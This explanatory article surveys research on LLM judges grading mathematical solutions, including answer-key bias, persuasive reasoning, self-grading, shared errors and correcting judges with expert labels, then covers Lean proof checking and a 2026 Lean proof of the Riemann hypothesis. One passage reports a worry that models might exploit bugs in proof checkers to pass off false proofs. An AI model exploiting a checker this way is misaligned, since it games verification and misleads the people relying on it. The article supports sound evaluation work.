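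Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer was causing the mistakes by adding 1 to the final answer in flawed solutions that four openly available models had accepted. The models then rejected between 51% and 87% of the altered solutions. A judge should reject a wrong answer anyway, so this alone doesn't show that the models had noticed the flawed reasoning, but their explanations changed too. When the researchers made the same change by replacing the model's internal representation of the answer, the model identified the flaw much more often.

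Models trained to score individual steps had a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions in VAIR. The researchers suspect that automatic training labels like Math-Shepherd's are partly responsible, because a strong model can often reach the right answer even after a bad step.

### Persuasive reasoning

A judge that can't work out the answer may accept one because its explanation sounds confident. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if answers to factual questions were correct, first without and then with the reasoning behind them. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 66.4% of all the answers without the reasoning and 79.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to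 18.8% because it used the reasoning to find mistakes, though it also rejected more correct answers.

All the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers when they saw reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than the one that wrote the other explanations. When the researchers inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, making it less fluent but not false, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer.

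### Safeguards for judge models

The certificate tests are the best evidence for hiding the answer key from the judge. An evaluator loses little by hiding it, since a program can compare the final answers and the judge can check only the steps. A judge that sees the answer after giving a first verdict is more likely to find the exact step containing the error, but it also withdraws some correct objections to solutions with right answers.

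An evaluator can also check whether the judge can solve the problem itself. Ren and colleagues found that judges miss shortcuts on problems they can't solve. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, a small 2026 study, an expensive judge praised a bug that did not fool a cheaper one. When both models tried the task three times, the expensive one succeeded once and made similar mistakes, while the cheaper one succeeded every time. Testing a judge this way cost no more than 15 pence. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice flaws, though, because the models in the VAIR study could solve the problems and still overlooked them.

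Some of the evidence for barring models from grading their own work is indirect. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something to a specification and then judge whether it met that specification. They adjusted the rate at which the verdicts matched the specification so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The adjusted rate was 0.58 when a model had written a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation. For right answers with incomplete explanations, it was −0.08, no better than chance.

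A model's approval of its own work is poor evidence that the work is right. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical mistakes in a set that physicians had confirmed. This pattern appeared when comparing models, but not when comparing topics within one model. With only ten models, it may reflect some other difference between them.

Direct evidence that judges favor their own solutions is weaker. In a study by Yeadon and colleagues, two judges graded solutions from their own model family, and neither consistently missed more errors in those solutions than in others. However, the samples were so small that the test could have detected only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

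Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, suggest a broader rule, which is to be wary of any judge that tends to fail on the same questions as the model it grades. For models i and j, they start from

excess joint failures = share of questions both fail − average of pᵢ × pⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the models' chances of failing a question of that difficulty. Suppose each model fails 10% of a set of equally easy questions. If their failures were independent, both would fail about 1% of them. If both fail 6%, the excess is 5 percentage points. The full index gives more weight to easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising.

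Among 18 models from six families, judges approved more wrong answers from models with which they had a higher index. The correlation was 0.51 on one set of questions and 0.44 on a separate set of mathematics problems. These results concern final answers, but a judge that shares a model's misconceptions will probably overlook them in the steps too.

Shared errors also limit how much a panel can improve on a single judge. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when they always make the same mistakes. Kuai and colleagues gained 3.5 percentage points of accuracy over a simple majority by giving less weight to judges whose errors coincided with those of other judges or the model under test. A panel offers little protection against a faulty answer key, because all seven judges in the certificate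 tests moved in the same direction.

Expert labels show how far to trust a judge's verdicts. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded results on six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all six benchmarks. Faulty questions or reference answers caused 63% of the problem cases, but grading mistakes were the main cause on two of the benchmarks.

The expert labels have to include clean solutions as well as flawed ones. Here are four of the physics judges, working without the answer.

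| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged | Clean solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.795 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.525 |

An evaluator who looked only at flawed solutions would choose DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which flags almost everything. With both columns, the evaluator can also correct a judge's count. If s is the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags and f the share of clean ones,

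true share of flawed solutions = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Claude Fable 5 flagged 35.0% of the solutions, which gives a corrected estimate of (0.350 − 0.039) / (0.726 − 0.039) = 45%, the same share as in the expert labels. This match is guaranteed because s and f come from the same solutions. On new solutions, the correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. It also requires s to be well above f. For DeepSeek-V4 Flash, s − f is only 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would change the estimate by 20 points.

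The experts and the judge also have to use the same rules. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) uses a grading prompt under which a solution fails if it has an unjustified leap or a wrong final answer. A judge that followed this prompt perfectly would seem too harsh if its grades were compared with expert labels that allow plausible claims without proof.

### Proof checking in Lean

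*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as a mathematical proof with every step checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, the user writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules.

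Lean would reject the earlier "proof" that 3²ⁿ − 1 is always divisible by 8, which checks only three cases. It would accept a proof that starts from n = 1 and then uses

9ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 = 9(9ⁿ − 1) + 8

If 9ⁿ − 1 is a multiple of 8, so is the right-hand side, and the claim passes from each n to the next.

In ordinary writing, a bad argument can reach a true result. The proof assistant Lean accepts a statement as a theorem only if its proof passes, so checking the answer also checks the path. An author can still add an assumption without proving it, so a reviewer has to list the assumptions (axioms) the theorem depends on. After this check, a model's share of correct results is the same as its share of valid proofs.

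Lean can't grade an ordinary written solution directly. Someone first has to translate it, and a model that does the translation may repair a gap in the reasoning. For example, it might turn the three checked cases into the complete proof above. The Lean version would pass, but the original solution would still be unsound. Lean accepts any valid method, including an exhaustive search, so a pass doesn't show that a solution used the skill the question was meant to test. Lean also can't confirm that an equation describes a real violin.

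### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. No person could have read that in a day, but by the next day Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

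The certification answered four questions from a blog post published the week before, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the Lean statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
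- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof relies on no other unproved assumptions.

Using several checkers matters because a checker is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried a model might exploit one to pass off a false proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including one Breitner wrote, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

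On November 25, a version of the proof appeared with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had checked the original and also confirmed the shorter version. Both are equally valid, so passing the checker doesn't show how much of a proof is necessary.

### What the checker can't settle

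The kernel can't check whether a statement is the one its author intended. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. If the code requires only a proof that *some* numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ, then setting a, b and c to 1 and n to 3 is enough, since 1 + 1 is not 1.

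A Lean proof can also be correct but prove less than a reader expects. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, Xena found that the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

For the Riemann hypothesis, checking the statement was easy because the definitions were already in Mathlib. Other statements take far more work to check. To be sure that a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups proves the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 12, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones.

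Even a perfectly translated statement can answer the wrong question. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines a public services plan and a checked proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would have to wait too long. The proof is valid, but the definition of a permitted plan included no limit on waiting times.

A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that people can learn from it. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to the Riemann proof in the style of ordinary number theory. The November 22 version is 265 pages long and still incomplete. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a full explanation of why.
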